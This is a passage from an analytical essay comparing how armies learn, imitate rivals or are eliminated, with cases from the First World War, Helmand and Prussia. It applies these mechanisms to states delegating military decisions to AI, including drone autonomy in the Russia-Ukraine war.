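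Cowan (2019), in *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916-1917*, gives the high command more of the credit. The reports circulated quickly but contradicted one another, so the high command wrote a manual, *Defensive battle*, and ran week-long courses for the officers who would have to apply it. Even then, experienced officers who had learned opposite lessons from the same battle kept arguing. Below and his chief of staff had the most recent experience of commanding an army in such a battle, yet in their report of January 1917 they still told defenders to resist to the death if need be.

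Cowan, Hunzeker and Harkness, and the historian Sanders Marble supply dates for comparing the two armies.

| When | German defence | British attack |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1915 | October: doctrine calls for at least two widely separated positions | Attacks in waves are standard |
| July 1916 | The Somme begins, and units gradually shift to shell holes | Some divisions experiment after the first day's losses |
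| Winter 1916–17 | December: *Defensive battle* appears. February: courses begin | February: Training Branch and the platoon manual |
| Spring 1917 | By mid-April, perhaps 500 to 600 officers have taken the courses | Headquarters collects and circulates front-line experiments |
| Later | September 1917: a much longer edition of the manual | Mid-1918: an Inspector-General of Training takes up his post |

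The German army had an official remedy five months after July 1916 and the British army had one after seven, a smaller gap than the German army's reputation would suggest.

Issuing a manual didn't change the whole army, though. One German division was still giving orders based on the old tactics on 28 March 1917, two weeks before the British attacked it at Arras. The 3rd Bavarian Infantry Division, which had practised counterattacks for months, suffered little more than a third as many casualties at Arras as on the Somme. Nine months after the Somme began, the new tactics worked well where troops had learned them, but many troops had not. The British and French were also learning. Between June and November 1917 they inflicted six heavy local defeats on the Germans, often by advancing only a short way and shelling the ground that counterattacking troops had to cross.

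Hunzeker explains the differences between the armies mainly by how they were organised. In 1914 the German army had about 3,000 staff officers for 761,000 soldiers, and the British army had fewer than 450 for 247,000, or roughly half as many per soldier. The British force in France then grew from six divisions to 70 by the end of 1916, and the few trained staff officers had to help build this army while working out how it should fight. Headquarters stopped rotating its senior staff officers through the front lines because too many were dying. British units had also traditionally trained themselves, so a good idea in one division could easily fail to spread to others.

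Changes of personnel may have helped the German army adopt new tactics. Cowan finds that 13 corps commanders, a third of those on the Western Front, moved to other jobs or lost their posts between August 1916 and April 1917. Cowan can't tell whether the high command meant to clear out opponents of the new tactics, but their removal certainly weakened resistance. Replacing commanders is a form of selection inside a state, and it can change an army even if no individual changes their mind.

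The French army is the hardest to rank. It comes last in Michael Kihntopf's review of Hunzeker's book, even though the Germans borrowed some of its ideas, because political quarrels and distrust of ordinary soldiers kept the French from adopting those ideas throughout the army. Jonathan Krause, whose book Douglas Porch reviewed for H-France, argues that in early 1915 the French were ahead of the Germans in infiltration tactics and in coordinating infantry with artillery. Philpott and Boff (2019), in *Introduction*, think the French had overtaken the Germans by late 1916, and that Germany had lost the race to innovate by the last months of the war. They think German staff officers often responded to failure by tightening control when they should have questioned their own ideas.

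According to the publisher's summary of Hunzeker's book, by contrast, only the German army put the whole set of new methods into practice. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Hunzeker asks which army came closest to the methods that seem best in hindsight, while Philpott and Boff ask which could respond to the enemy's latest move. An army's ability to respond to the enemy probably matters more to its state's survival. All three armies fought very differently in 1918 than in 1914, though the change took years, during which they suffered millions of casualties.

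Kihntopf also notes that French aircraft and tank units developed uniform methods and training without the quarrels that held back the infantry. New branches have fewer old habits to defend, so they may be a better guide than the infantry to how drone units learn.

### Helmand

British troops went into Helmand in spring 2006 and within months were struggling to hold small outposts against the Taliban. Farrell (2013), in *Back from the Brink*, writes that they came close to a humiliating defeat and adapted gradually from 2007. His earlier article, summarised in Small Wars Journal, describes brigades trying different ways of using their combat power. From late 2007 they focused more on winning over the population.

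Each brigade stayed for six months. The fourth was the first to make the population its main concern, so this change took about eighteen months, more than three times as long as the German army took to produce its manual in 1916. *Are we a learning organisation?* quotes the American writer Bing West as saying that for several years each regiment tried a different approach. In Farrell's theory, changes of leader help armed forces adapt, but in Helmand they also sent home people who had just learned how the province worked.

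In *COIN Machine*, Farrell and Stuart Gordon (2009) judged the British effort a little creaky but "fit for purpose" and found that the military had become much better at counterinsurgency. That June, Farrell told a House of Commons committee that the British kept having to relearn what they had forgotten. Both judgements can be true if successive brigades got better at this particular war while the army as a whole was bad at remembering.

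The improvement didn't decide the war. British combat troops left Helmand in 2014, and the Taliban retook most of the province within about two years. Farrell called his 2017 history of the war *Unwinnable*. The British government could always end the army's difficulties by bringing it home, which a state defending its own territory can't do.

An earlier campaign shows how this option can cut learning short. In 1960 and 1961 a British force fought insurgents in the Southern Cameroons, a West African territory that Britain was about to leave. Hunzeker and Harkness find that the force correctly identified why it was failing. Its raids seldom surprised the insurgents, it had too few translators to question prisoners quickly, and the law forbade soldiers to fire unless they were fired on first. The government could have sent more troops and changed the rules, but it withdrew the force after fifteen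 months. In *Military maladaptation*, Harkness and Hunzeker point out that the force met all the conditions researchers had thought sufficient for adaptation, including decentralised control and a clear threat. They conclude that politicians blocked changes that came from below.

### Measuring the wrong thing

The political scientist Stephen Rosen argued in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that innovation in wartime is harder than it looks. Armies judge their progress by measures that suit the strategy they began with. If the strategy is wrong, those measures can keep showing success, and collecting more of the same information doesn't help. An army has to find a new measure before it can tell which new methods work, and then it needs time to train people and build equipment, so the war may be nearly over before the new methods are ready to use.

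The Somme supports the first half of this argument. General von Below judged his defence by whether it held or retook ground, and by that measure it was succeeding, since the British and French never broke through. Some senior German officers complained that the ground wasn't worth the casualties. Under the new manual, which partly adopted their measure, commanders had to consider whether retaking a lost position was worth the losses. The high command produced the manual only after Hindenburg and Ludendorff had taken over in August 1916, so better reports from the front might not have been enough to change the doctrine without new leaders.

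Britain's Admiralty made a similar mistake at sea. In early 1917 it resisted putting merchant ships into convoys, partly because its figures showed about 2,500 arrivals a week at British ports, far too many to escort. Most of these were short coastal trips. Only about 140 were ocean-going ships, few enough for the navy to escort. Once officials had the right figure, convoys looked practical, and the Admiralty approved them at the end of April, three months after Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare.

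Rosen's point about time depends on how long the war lasts. The First World War went on for more than four years, so a remedy that took five or twenty months could still be useful. Some armies made little use of the time, as Italy's eleven bloody offensives on the Isonzo river suggest. In a war of a few weeks, neither the British nor the German army would have finished diagnosing its problem. War can also shorten some delays. Rosen thought peacetime innovation often has to wait for officers who believe in it to reach senior posts. Philpott and Boff note that Foch and Pétain, who had taught new ideas at the French staff college before 1914, rose to the top during the war and could then apply them.

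Helmand fits Rosen's argument better than the Western Front does. A brigade could win nearly every firefight and still lose the support of the people it was meant to protect, and it might not find out for years. During a six-month tour, it could count Taliban casualties but could not tell whether a district had become safer.

### Changes that make an army worse

Rosen worried that armies change too little or too late. In *Dangerous Changes* (2022), the political scientist Kendrick Kuo argued that innovation can also weaken an army. The danger is greatest when an armed force has more commitments than its resources can support. It then has reason to gamble on a new capability, taking resources from older ones before anyone knows whether the new one works. Kuo's main example is the British Army between the world wars, which put too much faith in tanks fighting largely on their own. The army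 suffered for this in North Africa, where German forces combined tanks with anti-tank guns and infantry.

That gamble took place in peacetime, when there was no enemy to expose it. But war may not correct such mistakes quickly either, as the British waves of 1915 show. Hunzeker and Harkness write that some of the flexible attacks of late 1916 resembled tactics that British units had used in 1914 and early 1915. In between, the army had made a change that left its infantry worse at attacking, and undoing that change took almost two years of fighting.

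German elastic defence was a better idea, but it had drawbacks. It required more of divisional commanders just as the army was running short of experienced ones. General Gerhard Tappen, who led a division in Flanders in 1917, complained that it taught soldiers they could escape enemy fire by retreating. Cowan thinks that overall the new tactics saved lives and raised morale, and the 3rd Bavarian division's losses support this view.

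The German offensives of spring 1918 fit Kuo's argument more closely. Germany was running out of men, and American troops were arriving in growing numbers. The army put its fittest soldiers and best equipment into selected attack divisions and left the others to hold trenches with what remained. The attacks gained more ground than any since 1914, but the army lost many of those soldiers without ending the war. When the Allies counterattacked that summer, the German divisions facing them were much weaker. The danger Kuo describes may therefore be worse in war than in peace, because a losing army has the widest gap between what it must do and the resources it has.

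An army short of soldiers could make the same mistake with AI. It might let machines choose targets so that it could train fewer people to do so, and then have nobody to take over when the enemy learned to deceive the machines. Whether it could recover would depend on how quickly it noticed the problem and whether it had kept enough of the old skill to rebuild.

### What armies keep

Learning has a smaller long-term effect if armies later forget what they learned in war. The earlier estimate that learning could raise average delegation by 4.8 percentage points a decade assumed that armies kept everything they had learned. If they kept only a third, the rise would be 1.6 points a decade, which is still about three times the rise from elimination, even with states weighted by territory.

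Armies can forget lessons before a war ends. Cowan notes that the German army repeated some mistakes in 1918 that it had corrected in 1917. The British army's record of learning after wars is uneven. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the army's reforms between 1902 and 1914, after the Boer War in South Africa, produced lasting improvements in training and tactics, which was rare in its history. Yet in Kihntopf's account of Hunzeker's book, the army continued to leave units to train themselves even after that war.

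Germany began studying the lessons of the First World War sooner than Britain did. General Hans von Seeckt set several hundred German officers to work on them in December 1919, while Britain did not appoint a committee for the purpose until 1932. In France, Barry Posen argues in Philpott and Boff's summary, politicians let the army stagnate in the tactics of 1918. Those tactics had won the last war, but they served France badly against Germany in 1940.

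Armies also drop lessons from wars they don't want to fight again. In *Learning to Forget* (2013), the historian David Fitzgerald traced how the US Army turned away from counterinsurgency after Vietnam and concentrated on a possible war with the Soviet Union in Europe. In Iraq, the Army had to relearn much of what it had dropped. A state that expects to face the same enemy again has far more reason to keep its wartime methods than one that has just left a distant war.

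Armed forces may keep equipment more easily than skills. The Allies kept the radar and computing machines that had aimed their anti-aircraft guns in the Second World War, but an army can forget how to fight insurgents if it stops teaching the subject. Delegation to AI could last by default if an army builds it into its software, though a government could still end it with an order.

States can also learn from wars they didn't fight, though they may draw the wrong lessons. European armies sent officers to watch the American Civil War, but the historian Jay Luvaas found in *The Military Legacy of the Civil War* (1959) that the Europeans tended to see support for what they already believed. Dozens of foreign observers followed the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905. They saw trenches, barbed wire and machine guns, but they also saw Japan win by attacking, and many concluded that determined infantry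 could still succeed. Hunzeker told Filipoff that the armies of 1914 had tried to learn from both that war and the Boer War, and that some tactics they tested before 1914 looked strikingly like those they used in 1918. They already knew of much that would work, but they couldn't tell which ideas were right until they fought.

### Prussia after 1806

Prussia reformed its army mostly between wars. Napoleon destroyed the main Prussian armies at Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October 1806 and entered Berlin within two weeks. The remaining Prussian forces fought on beside the Russians until the following summer, but they were too weak and had too little time to rebuild the army.

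Prussia came close to elimination, since Napoleon could have abolished it altogether. According to the peace treaty, he returned part of its territory out of regard for the Russian tsar. Prussia therefore survived largely because another power wanted it to.

Reform began in July 1807, the same month as the peace, when the king set up a commission under General Gerhard von Scharnhorst. It removed many officers who had failed, and in 1808 the king opened commissions to men who weren't nobles. That year Napoleon limited the army to 42,000 men, so the reformers gave some recruits short training and sent them home as a reserve. New regulations in 1812 gave more room to skirmishers, who fought in loose order as French infantry often did. By August 1813 Prussia was back at war with more than 250,000 men under arms, and in October it helped a coalition beat Napoleon at Leipzig.

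The Prussian case mostly supports the idea that fear drives states to imitate their rivals in peacetime, because Prussia made its main changes during almost six years when it was not fighting France, the country it was copying. The defeat at Jena discredited the people who had resisted reform. Scharnhorst had been urging changes for years before the battle, so the war gave him the authority to act more than new ideas.

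Part of the last step can be credited to learning during war. The king ended most exemptions from military service in February 1813 and created a national militia in March, as the new war with France began. Without that emergency, universal service might have remained too controversial. A law of September 1814 made it permanent. Hunzeker and Harkness also trace the continuous history of the general staff, whose officers later helped the German army learn on the Western Front, to 1814.

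## What each mechanism predicts about timing

Prussia's army reforms took about six years. Elimination should take far longer to change how a whole system of states fights. Learning can be faster than the Prussian reforms, but only during a war. Simple models help compare the mechanisms, but most of their rates are invented, so only the rough size and shape of the results matter.

### Elimination over generations

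Some states delegate a certain kind of decision to machines, and the rest are laggards. In the model, no state changes its practice, no new states appear, and laggards disappear at a yearly rate that is higher by s than the rate for delegators. The odds of delegation, meaning the number of delegating states per laggard, then grow at rate s:

Odds after t years = starting odds × e^(st)

When 10% of states delegate, the odds are 1 to 9. When 90% do, they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times as high. The rise from 10% to 90% therefore takes ln 81 / s years, or about 4.4 / s.

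| Extra yearly risk for laggards (s) | Years for delegation to go from 10% to 90% of states |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 4,400 |
| 0.01 | About 440 |
| 0.1 | About 44 |

If states that don't delegate to AI died at the pre-1945 rate of about 5 in 1,000 a year and delegators never did, delegators would take nearly 900 years to rise from 10% to 90% of all states. In a world of 200 states, 20 of which delegate, about 178 of the other 180 would have to die.

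Fewer states have to be eliminated if we weight them by military power. If delegators' power grew 2 percentage points a year faster than laggards', delegators' share of total power would go from 10% to 90% in about 220 years.

Elimination may also go faster within a region. By Levine and Modica's count, China had five gaps between periods of single rule in 2,234 years, which works out to about 125 years each. Similar calculations give about 105 years for Egypt and 96 for Persia. If a gap is roughly the time one state needed to absorb its rivals, and the winners had better methods, s was around 0.04. State deaths also come in bursts, as in Napoleon's Germany, so a long-run average can hide a few years of rapid elimination.

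### Learning in steps

During a war, an army might replace its old practice at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, or about 39% of what remains every twelve months. At that rate, the share of decisions left to people would fall from 90% to 10% in about 4.4 years of fighting (ln 9 / 0.5).

Many wars are shorter than that, and armies forget some of what they learn. Suppose a hypothetical state fights for two years in every twenty. After each war it loses half of the delegation it gained in that war, and in peacetime it changes 1% of its remaining old practice each year.

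| War | Decisions delegated when it starts | When it ends | After the post-war loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 67% | 38% |
| Second | 49% | 81% | 65% |
| Third | 71% | 89% | 80% |
| Fourth | 83% | 94% | 89% |

In these figures, delegation jumps during each war, slips back when the war ends, and then rises slowly until the next one. It first passes 90% about 61 years after the state's first war began, though the state has fought for only seven of those years. Without wars, reaching 90% would take about 220 years.

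The staircase may be visible only in the records of individual states. If states fight at different times, their steps average out and delegation across the world rises fairly smoothly. A general war would produce a step in the world average too.

### Imitation before a war

A frightened government doesn't need to wait for a war. It should delegate when:

Believed chance of war × expected extra cost of fighting as a laggard > cost of delegating

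Delegating carries a risk of accidents and weakens control over the use of force, in addition to its financial expense. If lagging would do 50 units of harm in a war and delegating does 5 in total, a government should delegate when it puts the chance of war above 10%. Among ten governments that put the chance at 2%, 4% and so on up to 20%, five would delegate. If a rival's impressive demonstration led them all to double their estimate of the harm from lagging, the threshold would fall to 5% and three more would delegate.

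Delegation can therefore rise as fast as opinions change and ministries can buy equipment. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as driven by the expectation that the first state to get there will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Karl Mueller had argued in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that leaders' beliefs about progress matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress.

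Those beliefs could be badly wrong. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, and that some senior US officials still doubted the evidence. A rival's progress in AI is unlikely to leave such a clear trace. Governments may therefore delegate years before they have good reason to, or years after. A government that expects a short war has more reason to delegate early, because it won't have time to learn during the fighting.

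But fear can also lead a state to let a rival go first. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might prefer to follow closely behind the United States and exploit what American developers discover. A close follower would delegate soon after the leader and could avoid some of the leader's mistakes.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

| | Elimination | Learning within wars | Imitation from fear |
|---|---|---|---|
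| When delegation rises | Over generations, or in bursts of conquest | During wars, in steps | When governments come to fear war or lagging, often before any fighting |
| Who moves first | Nobody has to change, since existing delegators outlast the rest | States at war, especially those with a problem that delegation could fix | Threatened states that can afford it |
| Whether it reverses in peace | No, unless survivors change for other reasons | Partly, as armies forget | Only if fear fades or the costs turn out higher |
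| In a world without major war | Almost no change | Small steps in small wars | Continues as long as governments expect war |
| What would count against it | Delegation spreads while few states die | Armies at war delegate no faster than similar armies at peace | Threatened states that could delegate wait until they are fighting |

The best test of these mechanisms is a long peace in which governments still fear war. Imitation should increase delegation during that peace, while the other mechanisms should barely change it. If governments that fear war and have enough money to delegate still wait until their first defeats to do so, learning is the better explanation.

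Some cases will fit more than one column. A government that delegates after watching a neighbour's war is imitating, but the neighbour may have discovered the method by learning. Asking what the government knew when it acted helps to classify such cases. A state has learned from the war if it changes its rules because its own drones keep missing, but it has imitated if it changes them because a rival held a parade.

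### Could AI make elimination fast?

These models assume that future rates will resemble past ones. For elimination to be as fast as learning was in the example, s would have to be 1, which means about 63% of laggards would disappear in the first year even if no delegators did. Almost nothing could cause that except a weapon that let one state overpower most of the others.

Some writers think advanced AI could give one state military dominance over its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes two forms of dominance. In "subnuclear dominance", a state subdues its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. In a "strategic monopoly", the state also overturns the nuclear balance, and its rivals' fate depends on what it wants. AI might make this possible by revealing where submarines and mobile missile launchers are hidden. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes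 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, even against countries with nuclear weapons.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies two conditions that this argument needs. Superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would have to bring a sudden leap in military power and defeat nuclear deterrence. If the gains came gradually, rivals could see that they were losing and attack the project or steal its results. The technology would also spread across borders, so the leader probably wouldn't pull far enough ahead. Katzke and Futerman grant the two conditions only for the sake of argument, to show that they would make a race extremely dangerous.

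Even if conquest became fast, it might not spread delegation. The winner would be the state that led in AI research, and if that state still required a person to approve every strike, its conquests would spread that requirement instead. But Katzke and Futerman expect a decisive system to act autonomously, because they see autonomy as a key part of its military potential. If they're right, a state that insisted on human approval would give up much of its lead.

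James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time, and could never test the whole plan. If an attack depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only about 37%. Backups would improve the odds, but the defender could add decoys. Better missile defence wouldn't be enough to protect the attacker either, since the defender could smuggle nuclear weapons into the attacker's territory.

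Conditions on the battlefield also make quick victories harder. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that forces which spread out, hide and give ground are hard to break through, even for a clever attacker. Enemies also find ways to counter any weapon that gives one side a large advantage. And a state that wins may still fail to govern what it has conquered, as the United States did in Afghanistan and Iraq, so its methods may not spread.

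Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something people can't yet conceive of. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Their reply is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect any particular rate of conquest.

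The replies are also much stronger for nuclear states than for others. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones. Fearon writes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a breakaway territory with no nuclear weapons and no recognition from any UN member. Fast elimination, if it comes, seems most likely among weak states that no nuclear power will protect.

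### What nuclear weapons change

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike is worthwhile. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking, the prize must be worth at least:

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With D at 1,000 and I at 10, the prize must be worth 1,020 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, but only about 122 if the chance is 90%, and about 20 if it is 99%. AI could therefore make nuclear states much less safe if it made a strike nearly certain to work. Fearon's point about testing matters here because a leader who couldn't tell a 90% chance from a 99% one wouldn't know whether the attack was worth making.

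For a race to AGI, the same paper instead assumes that the first state to get there dominates completely, so the loser can't retaliate and waiting brings no safety. Fearon would reject that assumption, since the loser keeps its nuclear weapons until somebody destroys them.

Governments that expect fast elimination could start a war even if they are wrong. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), governments that feared for their country's survival might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear rival over activity that looks harmless, but they think an attack is more likely if the rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

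Nuclear weapons limit elimination as long as deterrence holds, because they make their owners very hard to conquer. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% as many people as the United States but can deter an invasion without a powerful ally. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but they include the great powers, whose methods other armies are most likely to copy.

Nuclear weapons also limit learning. The states with the most advanced AI have strong reasons to avoid a long war with each other, so they get few years of intense fighting against an equal. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A state that is losing on the battlefield can raise the risk of nuclear war instead of improving its army, so better targeting may matter less.

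States can still learn something from smaller wars. *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) examines the idea that nuclear weapons deter all-out war between two states but make low-level conflict between them more likely. Great powers could also learn from wars against non-nuclear states. But methods that work in a border clash or against a weak enemy may fail in a war between equals.

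### What armies must prepare in peacetime

In the learning model, an army can change as fast as it finds remedies, but delegation also needs equipment. An army might fly 10,000 drones a month but have chips for guidance software in only 2,000 of them. The software can then steer at most 20% of flights until supplies grow, however quickly crews learn. If a new chip factory takes more than two years to build, the first war in the earlier table would end with delegation at 20% instead of 67%.

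Such limits are likely to matter. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of small decisions before an army can use it. He suspects that the state that gains most from AGI in war may be the one that uses it to make its defence industry far more productive. Weisiger expects heavy fire to destroy systems so quickly that the rate of resupply limits what AI can do. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a war there could cut off supplies just when armies wanted more. Software also needs data, such as recordings of enemy vehicles in bad weather, and an army that did not collect it in peacetime will have to start during the war.

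Some military equipment takes longer to build and deploy than most wars last. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans its first patrol for around 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI speeds up science, a state may be unable to modify such systems fast enough to stay ahead of an adversary's new ways of defeating them.

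Peacetime preparation therefore connects imitation with learning. Fear of a rival can lead a government to buy chips, collect data and order weapons with an automatic mode, while its rules still require a person to approve each strike. Its measured delegation stays low, but when war comes it can switch on the automatic mode within days. Low delegation in peacetime is therefore weak evidence that a state would delegate little in a war, and its purchases may be a better guide.

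### When a rule requiring human control comes under strain

Under pure elimination, the rule disappears only when the states that keep it are conquered, so the danger is greatest during a run of conquests. In the model, the share of states keeping the rule falls fastest when half of all states already delegate.

Under learning, the strain comes early in a war that is going badly. In the first war of the earlier example, 35 of the 57 points gained come in the first year. Real armies need time to work out what is wrong, so the strain is probably worst in the months after the first failures, once commanders have decided that human approval is causing their delays. The end of the war is then the best time to restore the rule, because armies are already giving up some wartime practices.

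Fear can strain the rule before any war, especially when a government suspects that its rival is cheating. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that both hold back but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above about 11%. If the state that held back alone got −20 instead of 0, that chance would have to be above about 72%.

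The same calculation applies to a rule requiring human control. The more a government fears lagging, the more confident it must be that its rival is keeping the rule. That confidence is hard to get because a weapon with an automatic mode looks the same whether or not a person approves its strikes. Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House volume, sees a similar difficulty with data centres, since observers probably can't tell from outward signs alone whether the work inside is civilian or military.

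The stakes are highest in nuclear command, where pressure would peak in a crisis. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case for automating nuclear use, a step very few scholars support. Hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater drones leave less time to respond, and AI might miss fewer incoming attacks. Critics answer that automation would make nuclear forces more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Modern War Institute notes that the United States and China have committed to human control of nuclear decisions, but that North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. A government whose weapons can survive a first strike has more time to let a person decide, so submarines and launchers that are harder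 to find would ease some of the pressure to automate.

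## Russia and Ukraine: delegation under fire

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so by late 2026 the two armies had been fighting for almost five years. In the invented learning model, an army needs about 4.4 years of war to go from 10% to 90% delegation, so this war is long enough to be a fair test. Both armies now let software steer many of their drones over the last stretch of an attack, but they let it choose the target much less often, and mostly in trials.

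### From pilots to terminal guidance

In 2022, human pilots flew the small drones that attacked troops and vehicles. A first-person-view (FPV) drone carries a camera and an explosive, and its pilot steers by watching the video. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, so an enemy can break the link with radio noise. The link also tends to weaken just before impact, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings.

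Both armies looked for ways around jamming. Kirichenko (2025) describes drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which radio noise can't affect, and notes that countermeasures to them were already in development. Another way is terminal guidance, which can finish an attack after the link fails.

Sources disagree about when terminal guidance became common. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a Ukrainian account, dates its first wide use in Russian drones to 2024. But the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported after Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale. That September, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy told the United Nations that cheap drones had created zones where nothing could move, "and without AI yet", according to the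 Washington Examiner's *World is ‘living through the most destructive arms race’* (2025). Both armies most likely tested guidance software in 2024 and began using it widely during 2025.

*Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that Ukraine's short-range FPV drones were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025. Fixed-wing drones that can reach supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front got it next, and from spring 2026 they struck Russian convoys relentlessly. People still did most of the flying as of June 2026, according to *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare* (Hunder, 2026).

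### Weapons that look for their own targets

Russia's long-range, Iranian-designed Shahed drones originally flew without a pilot to coordinates that someone had entered before launch, so they did not choose their own targets. Frontliner dates the first confirmed Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control system to 19 June 2025. A person could still have watched the attack over the radio link and intervened, so we can't tell from the AI module alone whether a person or the drone chose the target.

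The V2U, a smaller Russian strike drone, identifies and selects targets independently, according to Frontliner, which reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025. Frontliner also reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute, described the V2U in April 2026 as the core of a Russian effort to speed up autonomy in combat. In 2026 Russia also unveiled the Geran-4, which Frontliner says can find and strike targets on its own. These reports mostly describe what the drones can do and don't establish how often Russian crews let them select and strike targets on their own.

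The best-documented use is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian experts and officials who had examined wreckage from this and other attacks. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals. Drones of this type had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers inside them. An operator had apparently sent the drone to a petrol station to look for objects it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching a target.

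This drone probably fits the description of an autonomous weapon that the chair of the UN expert group gave in September 2026. People chose the petrol station but left the software to select which object there to attack.

The evidence about the drones' hardware is stronger than the evidence about how they select targets. Reporters photographed the computers inside two drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made the computers. The investigation's account of what the software was trained to attack relies on Ukrainian specialists who had read the unencrypted code. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of the same investigation, says both armies had previously used AI in drones only to hit targets that an operator had chosen. That seems right for ordinary operations, but it leaves out at least one earlier test.

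| Year | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pilots fly attack drones | Pilots fly attack drones |
| 2023 | Software lists possible targets from aerial images, and people decide | Pilots still fly attack drones |
| 2024 | First guidance modules in combat | Many poor guidance kits fail, and a maker tests ten self-targeting drones |
| 2025 | A Shahed with an AI module (June) and the V2U (October) | Terminal guidance spreads among short-range drones |
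| 2026 | The Geran-4, and tests of self-targeting drones on Zaporizhzhia from May | Terminal guidance spreads to longer-range drones, and forces test self-targeting systems in Crimea |

### Jamming, missing soldiers and speed

Jamming explains the order of these events well, because terminal guidance solves the problem that jamming creates. The shortage of soldiers is a less direct cause. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian front-line units often have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. In some sectors, at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Analysts put the army's shortfall at 300,000 people, and Ukraine has filled many of the gaps with drones, ground robots and minefields.

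Replacing a soldier with a machine doesn't necessarily delegate the soldier's decisions. A person can drive a ground robot by remote control and decide on every shot. A shortage of soldiers pushes an army to delegate when the army also runs short of pilots, or when one pilot has to manage several machines at once.

Most of the reported drones that choose their own targets are Russian, even though Russia has more soldiers than Ukraine. If a shortage of soldiers were the main cause of delegation, we would expect Ukraine to have delegated more. Jamming fits this pattern better because it affects both armies. The comparison is weak, however, because investigators in Ukraine can examine Russian wreckage and show it to reporters, while much less is known about what Ukrainian drones do in Russian-held territory.

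Speed matters most in planning and air defence. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that Ukraine wants a single system to recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. A senior Ukrainian air-defence commander had earlier told Reuters he was worried about Russia's growing use of AI to plan attacks on cities, which could make each strike much quicker to prepare. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes commanders waiting hours or days because their information systems couldn't share data quickly. Software from the US company Palantir shortens that wait by combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors.

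All of this speeds up advice, but a person still decides what to do with it. As the advice arrives faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the delay, so each improvement in the software strengthens the case for removing the person from the decision.

### What the hit rates are worth

Kirichenko writes that AI raised the hit rate of Ukrainian FPV strikes from 30–50% to around 80%, but doesn't say who measured this. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives 80% as a rate that new drones could achieve if they succeeded, so the figure may have begun as a forecast.

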